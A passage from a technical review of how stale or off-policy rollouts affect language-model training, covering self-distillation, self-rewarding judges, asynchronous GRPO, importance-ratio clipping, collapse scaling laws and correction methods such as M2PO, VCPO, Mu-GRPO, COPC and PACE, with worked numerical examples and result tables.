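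A strong teacher isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues also distilled from the larger Qwen3-14B, which performed about as well as the later checkpoint when each answered alone. That student reached 19.2%, compared with 24.7% for one distilled directly from the later checkpoint. The extra updates don't explain the gain either, since the method also beat alternatives with the same total training budget. It's still not clear why restarting helps. According to Zhang and colleagues, the restarted student reaches a better region of weights than it would by continuing from the later checkpoint. It may benefit from good targets early on, before the first run's mistakes become entrenched, and they found the later teacher most useful at the start of the second run.

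A repeat of the experiment used no known answers. The student's majority vote supplied the label whenever more than half of its attempts agreed. Otherwise, the trainer used the later model's majority vote, provided more than half of that model's attempts agreed. Compared with using the student's votes throughout, this raised average accuracy from 26.8% to 30.0% for the smaller model and from 48.7% to 57.4% for the larger. On the problems passed to it, the later model's majority was more accurate than the student's. But on individual questions, as in the opening example, a model that has trained on its own votes can still come to assign 90% probability to a wrong answer, and a test of agreement will accept that answer.

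### When the label is a judgement

Essays and advice have no final answer to vote on, so a model has to judge them. In the self-rewarding language models that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the same model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them. The trainer then teaches the next model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one, and that model writes and scores the responses for the next round. Over three versions of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%.

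Freezing the judge keeps the standard constant, but an old judge may be unable to recognise answers better than any it could write, and the student has time to learn its weaknesses. Renewing the judge lets it improve with the student, but both may develop the same preferences. In Yuan and colleagues' work, responses more than doubled in length over the model's three versions, which could mean that they became more thorough or that the model had come to reward length. Judges are especially prone to errors that all prompts share, such as a preference for long answers. Wilson and colleagues found that updates based on a learned reward model matched the true direction measurably less well than updates based on votes.

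Updating the writer causes a separate problem, which *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses. Preference training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. As the model improves, even its worst responses become good, so the chosen and rejected responses grow more alike. The increase and decrease then nearly cancel, and the model learns little from the pair, however accurate the judge is.

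The solution is to take the chosen and rejected responses from different versions of the model. The original model supplies the rejected responses throughout, so they don't improve. The chosen ones are the best responses from the next version of the model, which is trained first for this purpose, much as Zhang and colleagues train ahead to obtain a teacher. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way won 29.4% of its AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons, against 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding and the same amount of computation. The old checkpoint is useful here because its answers are worse. That would make it a worse judge, but it reliably provides examples to avoid, at least until the student has improved so much that it learns nothing new from telling the chosen and rejected responses apart.

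## Why reinforcement learning on old rollouts goes wrong

Training on old rollouts can harm a model even though rewards from an answer checker don't go out of date. The reward only determines whether training makes a solution more or less likely, and an earlier checkpoint generated the solutions in the batch. If the model has changed a lot since then, the updates correct errors it no longer makes and miss new ones.

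### Why training systems let rollouts go stale

A language model writes one token at a time, but a trainer can process all the tokens of a finished rollout at once. Generation therefore takes up most of a training run, often over 70% of the time according to *BubbleSpec* (2026). Rollouts also vary widely in length. *TAILROLL* (2026) describes a workload in which the median response had 77 tokens, but the longest 1% had at least 2,664. *SortedRL* (2026) describes a batch of 512 samples in which 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, while 5% could run up to the token limit.

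A synchronous system waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before it updates the weights. Suppose eight machines each write one solution, and seven take 2 minutes while the eighth takes 10. The batch ties up 80 machine-minutes, but the machines work for only 24 of them. *BubbleSpec* reports that in real systems this idle time can exceed 60% of the time spent on rollouts.

An asynchronous system avoids the wait by starting new rollouts while the trainer is still updating the weights, but those rollouts then come from older weights than the ones being trained. Developers usually cap this lag, and *DORA* (2026) describes such a cap as the standard condition for guaranteeing that asynchronous optimisation converges.

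Some of the lag brings no benefit. Li and colleagues found that when generation outpaced training, finished rollouts waited in a queue because the trainer was too busy to use them, and each update made them one version older. Asynchrony doesn't necessarily keep the generating machines busy either. *TAILROLL* found that allowing more staleness didn't reduce the time they sat idle while a batch of rollouts was in progress. According to *Seer* (2025), many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it gives the most reliable results.

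### Staleness in a video game and in chatbots

OpenAI had this problem with OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. A game could last two hours, so waiting for complete games from the latest weights could have limited training to one update every two hours. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the machines playing the games at first still sent in their data only after a game ended, when it could be thousands of gradient steps old. The resulting updates were often useless or destructive.

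They switched to sending data about every 30 seconds of play. To measure the effect of the remaining delay, they held the data in a queue of adjustable length before training on it. An extra lag of about eight versions slowed learning significantly, even though it amounted to a few minutes in a project that lasted months. The final system aimed for a lag between zero and one version.

A fully synchronous run, which used only fresh data, learned about as much per update as the asynchronous run but took nearly three times as long to reach the same skill level. These tests covered only early training, and the lag tests ran at an eighth of the scale of OpenAI's last full run.

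*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied the same question for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses. The reward model stayed fixed, so only the text went stale. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts using PPO, the algorithm on which GRPO is based. The model wrote all the text for each round of $N$ updates before the round began, so the last update used text that was $N-1$ updates old.

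The model's summaries beat human-written ones most often at $N=1$, almost as often at $N=2$, and less often as $N$ rose to 64. When trained on older text, the model had to move just as far from its starting point to reach a given win rate, but it moved more slowly. Online DPO, which trains on a better and a worse response to the same prompt, was the most robust to old text and the only method that learned much at $N=64$. Larger models were also more robust, but using a larger reward model made no difference.

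Noukhovitch and colleagues then built an asynchronous system with a lag of one update. A chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B beat human-written responses 57.2% of the time whether they trained it synchronously or asynchronously, and asynchronous training took 38% less time. On grade-school maths problems, the asynchronous model scored 52.6% and the synchronous one 52.2%. Asynchronous training took 129 minutes instead of 218, which they describe as 68% faster. A 2.8-billion-parameter summariser trained 25% faster, but the asynchronous version also used faster software to generate its text, so the chatbot gives the cleanest comparison.

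Results for longer lags are mixed. *Part II* (2025), which describes a training system called ROLL Flash, reports that Qwen3-8B-Base did about as well with asynchrony settings of 2 and 8 (roughly, the number of versions by which rollouts may lag) as with synchronous training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 400 steps and found that it learned more slowly as they raised the limit on lag, most clearly at 8.

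### The GRPO objective

To see how old text can do damage, it helps to go through GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, one term at a time. For each problem, the behaviour policy writes a group of $G$ solutions $y_1,\dots,y_G$, and the checker gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of each solution is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon_A}$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon_A$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

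The trainer then changes the weights to increase

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{l=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,l}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,l},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,l}\Big]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in solution $i$, and $\rho_{i,l}$ is the importance ratio for its token $l$. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. The last term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model as it was before training.

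The ratio corrects for the rollouts having come from an older model. Suppose Monday's model solves 80% of its equations by substitution and 20% by elimination, and Friday's model does the reverse. When Friday's model trains on Monday's rollouts, substitution gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and elimination gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. These weights turn Monday's 80:20 mixture into Friday's 20:80, so on average the update matches what fresh rollouts would have produced.

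GRPO makes only part of this correction. The ratio for token 500 accounts for the change in that token's probability given the first 499, but not for whether the current model would still have written those 499. The trainer would need to multiply all the ratios together to account for that.

### How small differences multiply

If the current model is 0.2% more likely than the old one to write each token, every ratio is 1.002. Over a solution of 2,000 tokens, the product is $1.002^{2000}$, or about 54. If each token is 0.2% less likely, the product is about 0.018. A negligible change in each token's probability can therefore make a whole solution dominate the batch or contribute almost nothing to it.

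Imagine a batch of eight rollouts in which seven have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 54. The heavy one makes up 89% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(7\times1+54)^2}{7\times1^2+54^2}=\frac{3721}{2923}\approx1.3$$

With equal weights it would be 8. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the random error in an update depends roughly on this number, so the weighting that makes updates right on average also makes each one about as noisy as an update based on one or two fresh rollouts.

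A trainer can cap the weights to reduce the noise. A cap of 8 raises the effective sample size in the example from 1.3 to 3.2, but it also gives too little weight to the rollouts that have become much more likely under the current model. Huang and colleagues used this cap when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths with rollouts up to ten updates old. It delayed collapse longer than the other clipping and masking rules they had tried, but the run still collapsed. The effective sample size shrank first, then the gap between the model and the rollout policy grew rapidly, and reward and test accuracy fell sharply.

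The effective sample size can also be high when the data are useless. It depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so eight rollouts with a weight of 0.01 each have an effective sample size of 8, the maximum, even though the current model is 100 times less likely than the earlier checkpoint to write each of them.

A fall in effective sample size also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes runs with capped weights in which effective sample size fell and the runs then failed. The replay queue had been giving the trainer the same 48 responses for the first 33 updates, which made the weighting method look broken. Once every update got a new batch, the method learned steadily.

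### What clipping discards

GRPO avoids enormous weights by treating each token separately and limiting its ratio. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, this determines which tokens can influence the update:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token from a right solution | Counts | Counts | Discarded |
| Token from a wrong solution | Discarded | Counts | Counts |

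The trainer stops pushing up a token from a right solution once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and stops pushing down a token from a wrong solution once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. It can still correct tokens whose probabilities have moved the wrong way.

The upper limit affects rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 108%. The trainer can therefore keep reinforcing what the model usually writes, but it soon stops reinforcing an unusual step that worked.

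Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, trained models with GRPO at several levels of staleness. With older rollouts, the trainer clipped more tokens, and entropy, the variety in the model's next-token predictions, fell faster. Training also became less stable and in some cases collapsed, whereas training on fresh rollouts remained stable. They explain the loss of entropy with an approximate formula:

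$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}\big[\ln\pi(y_t),\ A_t\,X_t\big]$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy from an update, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\pi(y_t)$ the token's probability and $A_t$ its advantage. $X_t$ is 1 if the trainer keeps the token and 0 if it discards it. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when the updates favour tokens that were already likely. Reinforcing rare tokens would raise entropy, but most rare tokens from correct solutions lay outside the limits. Staleness makes this worse because the ratios have had more time to drift from 1.

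The lower limit also discards some rare tokens from wrong solutions, which ought to slow the loss of entropy. So we can't tell from the formula alone whether clipping raises or lowers entropy overall. Xi and colleagues tested this by moving the limits one at a time. Raising the upper limit improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy. Loosening the lower limit worsened performance and made entropy fall faster.

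They also found that tokens from wrong solutions dominated the updates. Models write longer answers to hard problems, which they tend to get wrong, and they get more problems wrong early in training. Lowering the probability of many tokens that are already unlikely can produce very large gradients, because the logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability nears zero. Low entropy then causes another problem, because eight nearly identical solutions will probably get the same reward and so have advantages of zero.

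### When the clip never acts

Some runs that are set up to use clipping never clip a token. Training software can either use the "old" probabilities recorded during generation or recalculate them with the current weights at the start of each update. If it recalculates them and makes only one update per batch, it divides each probability by itself, so every ratio is 1, however old the rollouts are.

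Pan found this in runs with verl, a software library for reinforcement learning. The runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school maths, and the machines generating rollouts loaded new weights only every 96 updates. Accuracy rose to 73–74%, then fell below 30% in all three runs. According to the logs, the trainer clipped nothing, even though the KL divergence between the old and current models reached 7 to 9 per token. At a divergence of 7, the current model typically gives a token about a thousandth of the probability that the old one did.

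When Pan used the recorded probabilities to weight the tokens, with a cap of 2, the same set-up finished at 76% to 79%. The old rollouts were usable as long as the trainer took their age into account. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes another version of asynchronous GRPO that makes one update per batch, where the clip has no effect for the same reason. The number of tokens the trainer clipped is therefore worth checking before attributing a run's outcome to clipping.

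### When training collapses

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* measures how staleness and the learning rate together determine whether and when a run collapses. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on 7,500 competition maths problems with plain GRPO. The generating machines loaded new weights every $S$ updates, so the lag grew from 0 to $S-1$ and then reset. They tried three values of $S$ and four constant learning rates. The table shows how many updates passed before reward suddenly dropped. The results were identical for both models.

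| Updates between synchronisations ($S$) | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on $S$ times the learning rate $\eta$. Every run was stable when this product was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the time between synchronisations therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. Additional runs of the 3B model with $S=32$ narrowed the boundary to between $2.56\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$.

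The time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, and the product of the two was always $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Longer gaps between synchronisations made more runs collapse, but not sooner.

Qwen3-8B followed the same timing rule on a different collection of maths problems. It collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three highest learning rates, but the product of learning rate and updates before collapse was twice as large, at $6.4\times10^{-5}$. The researchers tested this model only with $S=16$, so the result doesn't show whether the timing of its collapse is also independent of $S$.

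The agreement in the table is perfect partly because collapse times were measured coarsely. New weights reach the generating machines only every $S$ updates, so a collapse can show up in the rollouts only at those points. With $S=32$ and the highest learning rate, the first new version had already collapsed, which could have happened at any point in the previous 32 updates. Together, the Llama runs are compatible with any product between about $2.9\times10^{-5}$ and $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Most settings had only one run, but three runs with different random seeds gave the same collapse times for the 3B model at $S=32$.

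The laws may also describe a different kind of GRPO from the one the paper defines. The paper defines the ratio using the behaviour policy's probabilities, but its runs, like Pan's, used verl with one update per batch. If verl recalculated the old probabilities, the laws describe GRPO with no correction for staleness.

### How staleness could reinforce itself

The paper's explanation starts with the difference between the average update from old rollouts and the one that fresh rollouts would give. Call this bias $\delta_t$. If the generating machines last loaded new weights $k_t$ updates ago, then

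$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert\le C\,U\,k_t\,\eta$$

where $U$ limits how far one update can move the weights per unit of learning rate, and $C$ measures how sensitive the update is to the age of the rollouts. In $k_t$ updates, the weights can move by at most $U k_t\eta$. That movement changes both which solutions appear in the batch and how the ratios weight them. The paper assumes that both effects grow smoothly, so the bias can grow no faster than in proportion to the distance. The limit rises steadily between synchronisations and then drops to zero.

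The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction. A bias that pushed the weights back towards the last synchronised version might even stabilise the run. To cause a collapse, the bias has to push the model further in the direction it is already moving.

Group normalisation can create positive feedback on hard problems, pushing the model faster in the direction it is already moving. Suppose the model solved a problem in 10% of attempts at the last synchronisation and now solves it in 20%. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.3 for the old rollouts and would be 0.4 for fresh ones. Dividing by 0.3 instead of 0.4 makes the update a third larger. The effect reverses on problems that the model solves more than half the time. The calculation assumes large groups, and the effect vanishes in groups of two or three. Clipping also tends to counteract it. Positive overall feedback therefore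 has to be an assumption of the paper.

It then replaces the movement of all the weights with a single number, in what physicists call a mean-field model. The number $s_n$ measures how consistently the updates in cycle $n$ (the time between two synchronisations) point in one direction, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Leaving out the signal from the task itself, which the model assumes will fade, the next cycle's value is

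$$s_{n+1}=\Phi(\gamma s_n),\qquad \gamma\propto\frac{S-1}{2}\,\eta$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the feedback and $\Phi$ is a curve that rises with its input but never reaches 1. One simple choice is $\Phi(r)=r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. If $\gamma=0.5$ and $s$ starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.24, then 0.12, and dies away. If $\gamma=2$, it rises to 0.71, then 0.82, and settles at 0.87. The boundary is at $\gamma=1$, and because $\gamma$ depends on $(S-1)\eta$, a larger $S$ requires a proportionally smaller learning rate.

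The timing rule follows if $s$ quickly gets close to its maximum. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales its steps, so even a very strong and consistent gradient can't make the weights move much faster. The weights then move at a steady speed $v$ per unit of learning rate, and the run collapses when they are a certain distance $R$ from where they started. This happens when $\eta t=R/v$, whatever the value of $S$.

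This explanation holds only if the direction of travel persists even though each synchronisation resets the bias to zero. $R$ and $v$ must also be similar for every $S$, and the reward must collapse when the distance $R$ is crossed. The paper proposes tests of these conditions but doesn't claim to have run them.

The simple curve above also does not match the timings. With that curve, the updates would be only weakly consistent just above the boundary, so the weights would drift slowly. The run with $S=32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ should then have needed over 1.5 times as much cumulative learning rate to collapse as the run with $S=8$ and $10^{-6}$. The recorded figures are equal, and although the timing is coarse, the true figures could differ by at most a third. If the mechanism is right, the feedback probably starts abruptly at the boundary. The paper shows that other choices of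 $\Phi$ would allow this, but has no direct evidence that it happens.

### Rising reward can be delayed failure

Whatever the mechanism, a developer can easily mistake an unstable run for a stable one by stopping it too early. Suppose a developer trains the 3B model with $S=32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and it collapses after 32 updates. With a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the model improves for far longer but still collapses at update 320. A developer who stopped after 300 updates would see nothing wrong and could conclude that the lower learning rate had fixed the problem. The lower rate allows ten times as many updates before the collapse, but each is about a tenth of the size, so the model gets no further.

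Lowering the learning rate only slightly, to $8\times10^{-8}$, avoided the collapse. The run should have failed at about update 400 under the timing rule, but it was still stable after about 1,400. Test scores can't reliably distinguish stable runs from unstable ones early on, because they may rise in both.

The researchers also looked for a warning sign of collapse in the gradients by measuring how closely each gradient's direction matched that of the previous one. In the run that collapsed at update 320, this similarity fell to about the level of a stable run and rose again only shortly before the collapse.

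One recommendation is to use a quick set of trial runs to find both the stability boundary and the product that predicts when collapse will occur. The developer can then choose $S$ and the learning rate together, and test them for the full length of the real run. Differences in learning rate may partly explain why studies of longer lags disagree.

The numbers from one set-up don't apply to another. Pan's uncorrected runs, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, broke down after about 80 updates, whereas the Llama figure would have predicted 16. Pan used a different model, easier problems and far fewer responses per update. Methods that handle old rollouts differently, such as VCPO, M2PO and Mu-GRPO, may also move the boundary, so a developer who changes the training method would need to repeat the trials.

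## Methods for learning from old rollouts and how far they reach

Waiting for fresh rollouts wastes machine time, so researchers have looked for safer ways to train on old ones. Some methods change how much each token counts or how large a step the trainer takes. Others correct the estimate of how good each token was, or discard surplus rollouts before they reach the trainer. The staleness these methods reportedly tolerate ranges from about 8 updates to 1,024, but researchers counted different things to get these figures.

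### Dropping only the extreme tokens

When rollouts are old, GRPO's clip can discard many tokens whose probabilities have changed only moderately. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, propose a method called M2PO, which limits the drift of the whole batch instead. Ma (2025), in *Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO)*, gives the measure of drift as

$$\hat M_2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ln\rho_i\right)^2$$

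where $\rho_i$ is the importance ratio of token $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. Squaring the logarithms stops rises and falls in probability from cancelling out. If the total exceeds a limit, the trainer drops outlying tokens until it no longer does. The recommended limit is 0.04, which a batch would reach if every token's probability had changed by about 20%.

If 1,000 tokens in a batch of 10,000 have a ratio of 1.5, 20 have a ratio of 0.01, and the rest have a ratio of 1, the measure is 0.059. The 20 extreme tokens contribute more than two thirds of that. Dropping nine of them brings the measure below 0.04, so the trainer keeps all 1,000 moderate tokens, which GRPO would have discarded if they came from correct solutions.

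*Prosperity before Collapse* reports that training with M2PO on rollouts at least 256 updates old performed as well as training on fresh rollouts, for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

Huang and colleagues got a very different result when they ran M2PO with the recommended limit. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school maths with rollouts up to 12 updates old, and it collapsed. At times M2PO dropped nearly every token. Reducing the maximum rollout age to 10 updates didn't reliably help.

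They suspect the queue caused the difference. Theirs held rollouts of mixed ages, some spanning several model versions, whereas the original experiments appear to have used rollouts of one fixed age. A mixture could spread the ratios more widely. They had also deliberately chosen hardware known for large numerical discrepancies between generation and training. The hardware can't be the whole explanation, because synchronous training went smoothly in the same test.

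### Taking smaller steps when the batch is unreliable

Huang and colleagues' own method, VCPO, keeps the importance weights for whole rollouts, capped at 8, and adjusts the learning rate to the effective sample size:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS}}{\text{ESS}_{\text{fresh}}}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the normal learning rate and $\text{ESS}_{\text{fresh}}$ is the effective sample size of an equally large batch of fresh rollouts. The square root comes from the rule of thumb that, for Adam-family optimisers, a batch four times as large allows twice the learning rate. If eight rollouts have an effective sample size of only 1.3, the learning rate falls to about 40% of its normal value.

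VCPO also changes the baseline, the average reward that the trainer subtracts from each rollout's own. It uses a weighted average,

$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of rollout $i$, $R_i$ its reward and $\lVert g_i\rVert$ the size of its gradient. Suppose one rollout has a weight of 8 and a reward of 1, seven others have a weight of 1 and a reward of 0, and all have gradients of the same size. With the ordinary average of 0.125, the heavy rollout's coefficient in the update is 8 × 0.875, or 7. The weighted baseline is 64/71, or 0.90, which cuts that coefficient to 0.79. One rollout can then no longer dominate the update. Measuring the gradient of every rollout adds 19% to the time for each step.

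The table compares VCPO with synchronous training for Qwen2.5-7B. Countdown is a set of arithmetic puzzles, and the model can call software tools in the AIME runs.

| Test | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 updates | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 updates | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
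| AIME 2025 | 2 updates | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ for the whole run also prevented collapse on MATH-500, but the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Adjusting the rate batch by batch avoids slowing updates that don't need a lower rate. In a separate test with a lag of up to 12 updates, a penalty for moving away from the original model failed to prevent collapse and lowered the best accuracy.

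In a stress test, VCPO remained stable with a lag of up to 128 updates and matched synchronous training. If that run lasted 400 updates like the others, it was only about three times as long as the maximum lag.

### Wrong solutions the model would no longer write

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) make the strongest claim about staleness. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, they replaced the rollouts only once every 1,024 updates. GRPO's usual clip kept training stable but discarded so many tokens that the model learned less. When they widened the permitted range of probability ratios from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned well at first and then collapsed.

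They traced the collapse to wrong solutions. Training makes the tokens in these solutions less likely, and after hundreds of updates the current model may give a token less than a ten-thousandth of the probability the old model gave it. Removing only these extreme tokens from the updates didn't prevent the collapse, but keeping them and removing all the other tokens after the first extreme one did.

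This happens because GRPO's token ratios don't account for whether the current model would still have written the preceding text. Suppose a wrong solution contains a token with a ratio of 0.00001, followed by one with a ratio of 0.9. GRPO gives the second token a weight of 0.9, but that weight should also include the first token's ratio, which would make it 0.000009. As a result, much of the training discourages text that the model has almost no chance of writing. Those updates may do damage by also changing parameters that the model uses for everything else.

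Tian and colleagues' method, Mu-GRPO, keeps the wide limits but drops an entire wrong solution if it contains one of these extreme tokens. The current model generates enough rollouts for 1,024 updates, the trainer uses them all, and the process repeats. A run of 4,096 updates needs four rounds of generation, compared with 1,024 for ordinary GRPO with new rollouts every four updates.

The table below gives average accuracy on five maths tests. The numbers in the headings are updates per set of rollouts, and the last column compares total training times for ordinary GRPO and Mu-GRPO.

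| Model | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 1,024 | M2PO, 1,024 | Mu-GRPO, 1,024 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 21.4% | 22.9% | 22.7 → 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 → 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 20.5 → 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 41.2% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 58.2 → 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 61.9 → 51.3 |

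Infrequent generation lowered plain GRPO's scores by 4 to 9 points, and both corrections recovered most or all of the loss. M2PO did better than Mu-GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base but was slower on every model, and on two of them it took longer than GRPO with nearly fresh rollouts.

These scores can hide a late decline. Tian and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 200 updates and reported the one with the highest average on these same tests, so if a model peaked and then got worse, the reported scores would still come from its peak.

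*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) also takes the preceding text into account when weighting a token. Its method, MinPRO, beat M2PO by 1.4 points on average with Qwen3-8B-Base in the setting with staler rollouts.

### Judging a step by how the old model finished

Even when a token has the right weight, its advantage can be wrong. Suppose Monday's model makes a good substitution and then spoils the solution with an algebra mistake. The failed solution makes the substitution look bad, although Friday's model might have finished correctly from there. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem advantage staleness.

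Their method uses a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished solution. Let $V_j$ be the critic's prediction before token $j$, and $r_j$ any reward received at that token. The change in expectations at that token is

$$\delta_j=r_j+V_{j+1}-V_j$$

In the version they trained, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

where $\bar\rho_j$ is the importance ratio of a later token, kept within limits. Ordinary PPO, with the same settings, makes every $\bar\rho_j$ equal to 1.

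In the substitution example, suppose the critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after the substitution, falls to 0.1 after the mistake, and ends at 0 when the answer turns out to be wrong. The ordinary advantage of the substitution is 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.1, or −0.5. If the current model is half as likely to make the mistake, COPC halves the mistake's contribution to −0.3, and the advantage becomes −0.2, so the substitution gets much less of the blame.

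Hu and colleagues combine this advantage correction with a rule that drops tokens with extreme ratios. They expected that if one correction was strict, the other should be lenient, and tests at staleness levels of 8, 12 and 16 supported this. Loosening the limits on the advantage correction improved accuracy when the token-dropping rule was strict and reduced it when the rule was lenient.

On maths problems with tools, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 50.3% with COPC and 48.1% without the advantage correction. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 44.6% with COPC and 40.8% without the correction, and the version without it got much worse late in training. Only the advantage estimates differ in these comparisons, so they are good evidence that the correction helps.

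COPC reached similar final accuracy on AIME 2025 at staleness levels from 8 to 64. Each step took about 1% longer than with asynchronous PPO, and synchronous PPO took 1.7 times as long. The main accuracy tables include no synchronous run, so they don't show how much accuracy COPC still loses compared with training on fresh rollouts.

### Keeping finished rollouts from waiting

Another option is to keep the rollouts fresher. The AReaL system limits how far generation can run ahead of training. DORA allows only a fixed number of model versions at once, and waits for every rollout from the oldest before moving on. According to Li and colleagues, tight limits can leave machines idle, while loose ones let the data get older.

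PACE discards some finished rollouts that would otherwise get older in the queue. If the target is 100 finished rollouts and 150 are waiting, it aims to reject a third, and it smooths this fraction over time.

The simplest method, rejecting the oldest rollouts, could leave the model training mostly on easy problems, because long solutions take longer to generate and tend to come from harder problems. PACE counts a rollout's time in the queue in full, but discounts the time taken to generate it if newer weights still give the text similar probabilities, so it can keep a long solution that the current model might well have generated.

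| Method | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths with code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| PACE, ranked by total age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE, ranked by discounted writing time alone | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| PACE, full version | 41.3% | 47.9% |

For Qwen3-8B, removing surplus rollouts without considering waiting time did no better than unfiltered training, although this version used the same rule as the full version to decide how many to reject. Each training step took 28 seconds with the full version, 26 without filtering and 97 in synchronous training.

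These scores also come from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, here chosen from the first 300 updates. PACE doesn't alter the training objective, so a developer could combine it with one of the corrections above. Giving the trainer more machines could also shorten the queue, but Li and colleagues kept the allocation fixed.

### Old rollouts scored by a larger teacher

Old rollouts can harm distillation even when the teacher never changes. In Kang and colleagues' AsyncOPD experiments, the teacher is a separate, larger model, so only the rollouts come from earlier versions of the student.

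The update depends on the direction of the KL divergence. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the current student's, the two gradients at a given point in the text are

$$\text{forward: } -\sum_a q(a)\,\nabla\ln p(a)\qquad\qquad\text{reverse: } -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\,\nabla\ln p(a)$$

The forward KL weights $q(a)$ are fixed for a given text, but the reverse KL weights $p(a)$ change as the student trains, shifting away from the tokens whose scores the system stored. This helps explain why forward KL tolerated old rollouts better.

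The logarithm in the reverse gradient acts as the token's advantage. It is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Suppose the teacher gives "12" a probability of 0.60, the old student gave it 0.30, and the current student gives it 0.75. The old advantage was $\ln(0.60/0.30)$, or +0.69, so training on that value would raise the student's probability further. The current advantage is $\ln(0.60/0.75)$, or −0.22, because the student has overshot the teacher's probability. Recomputing the advantage reverses the direction of the update, and the trainer can do this with the stored teacher score and the current student's probability.

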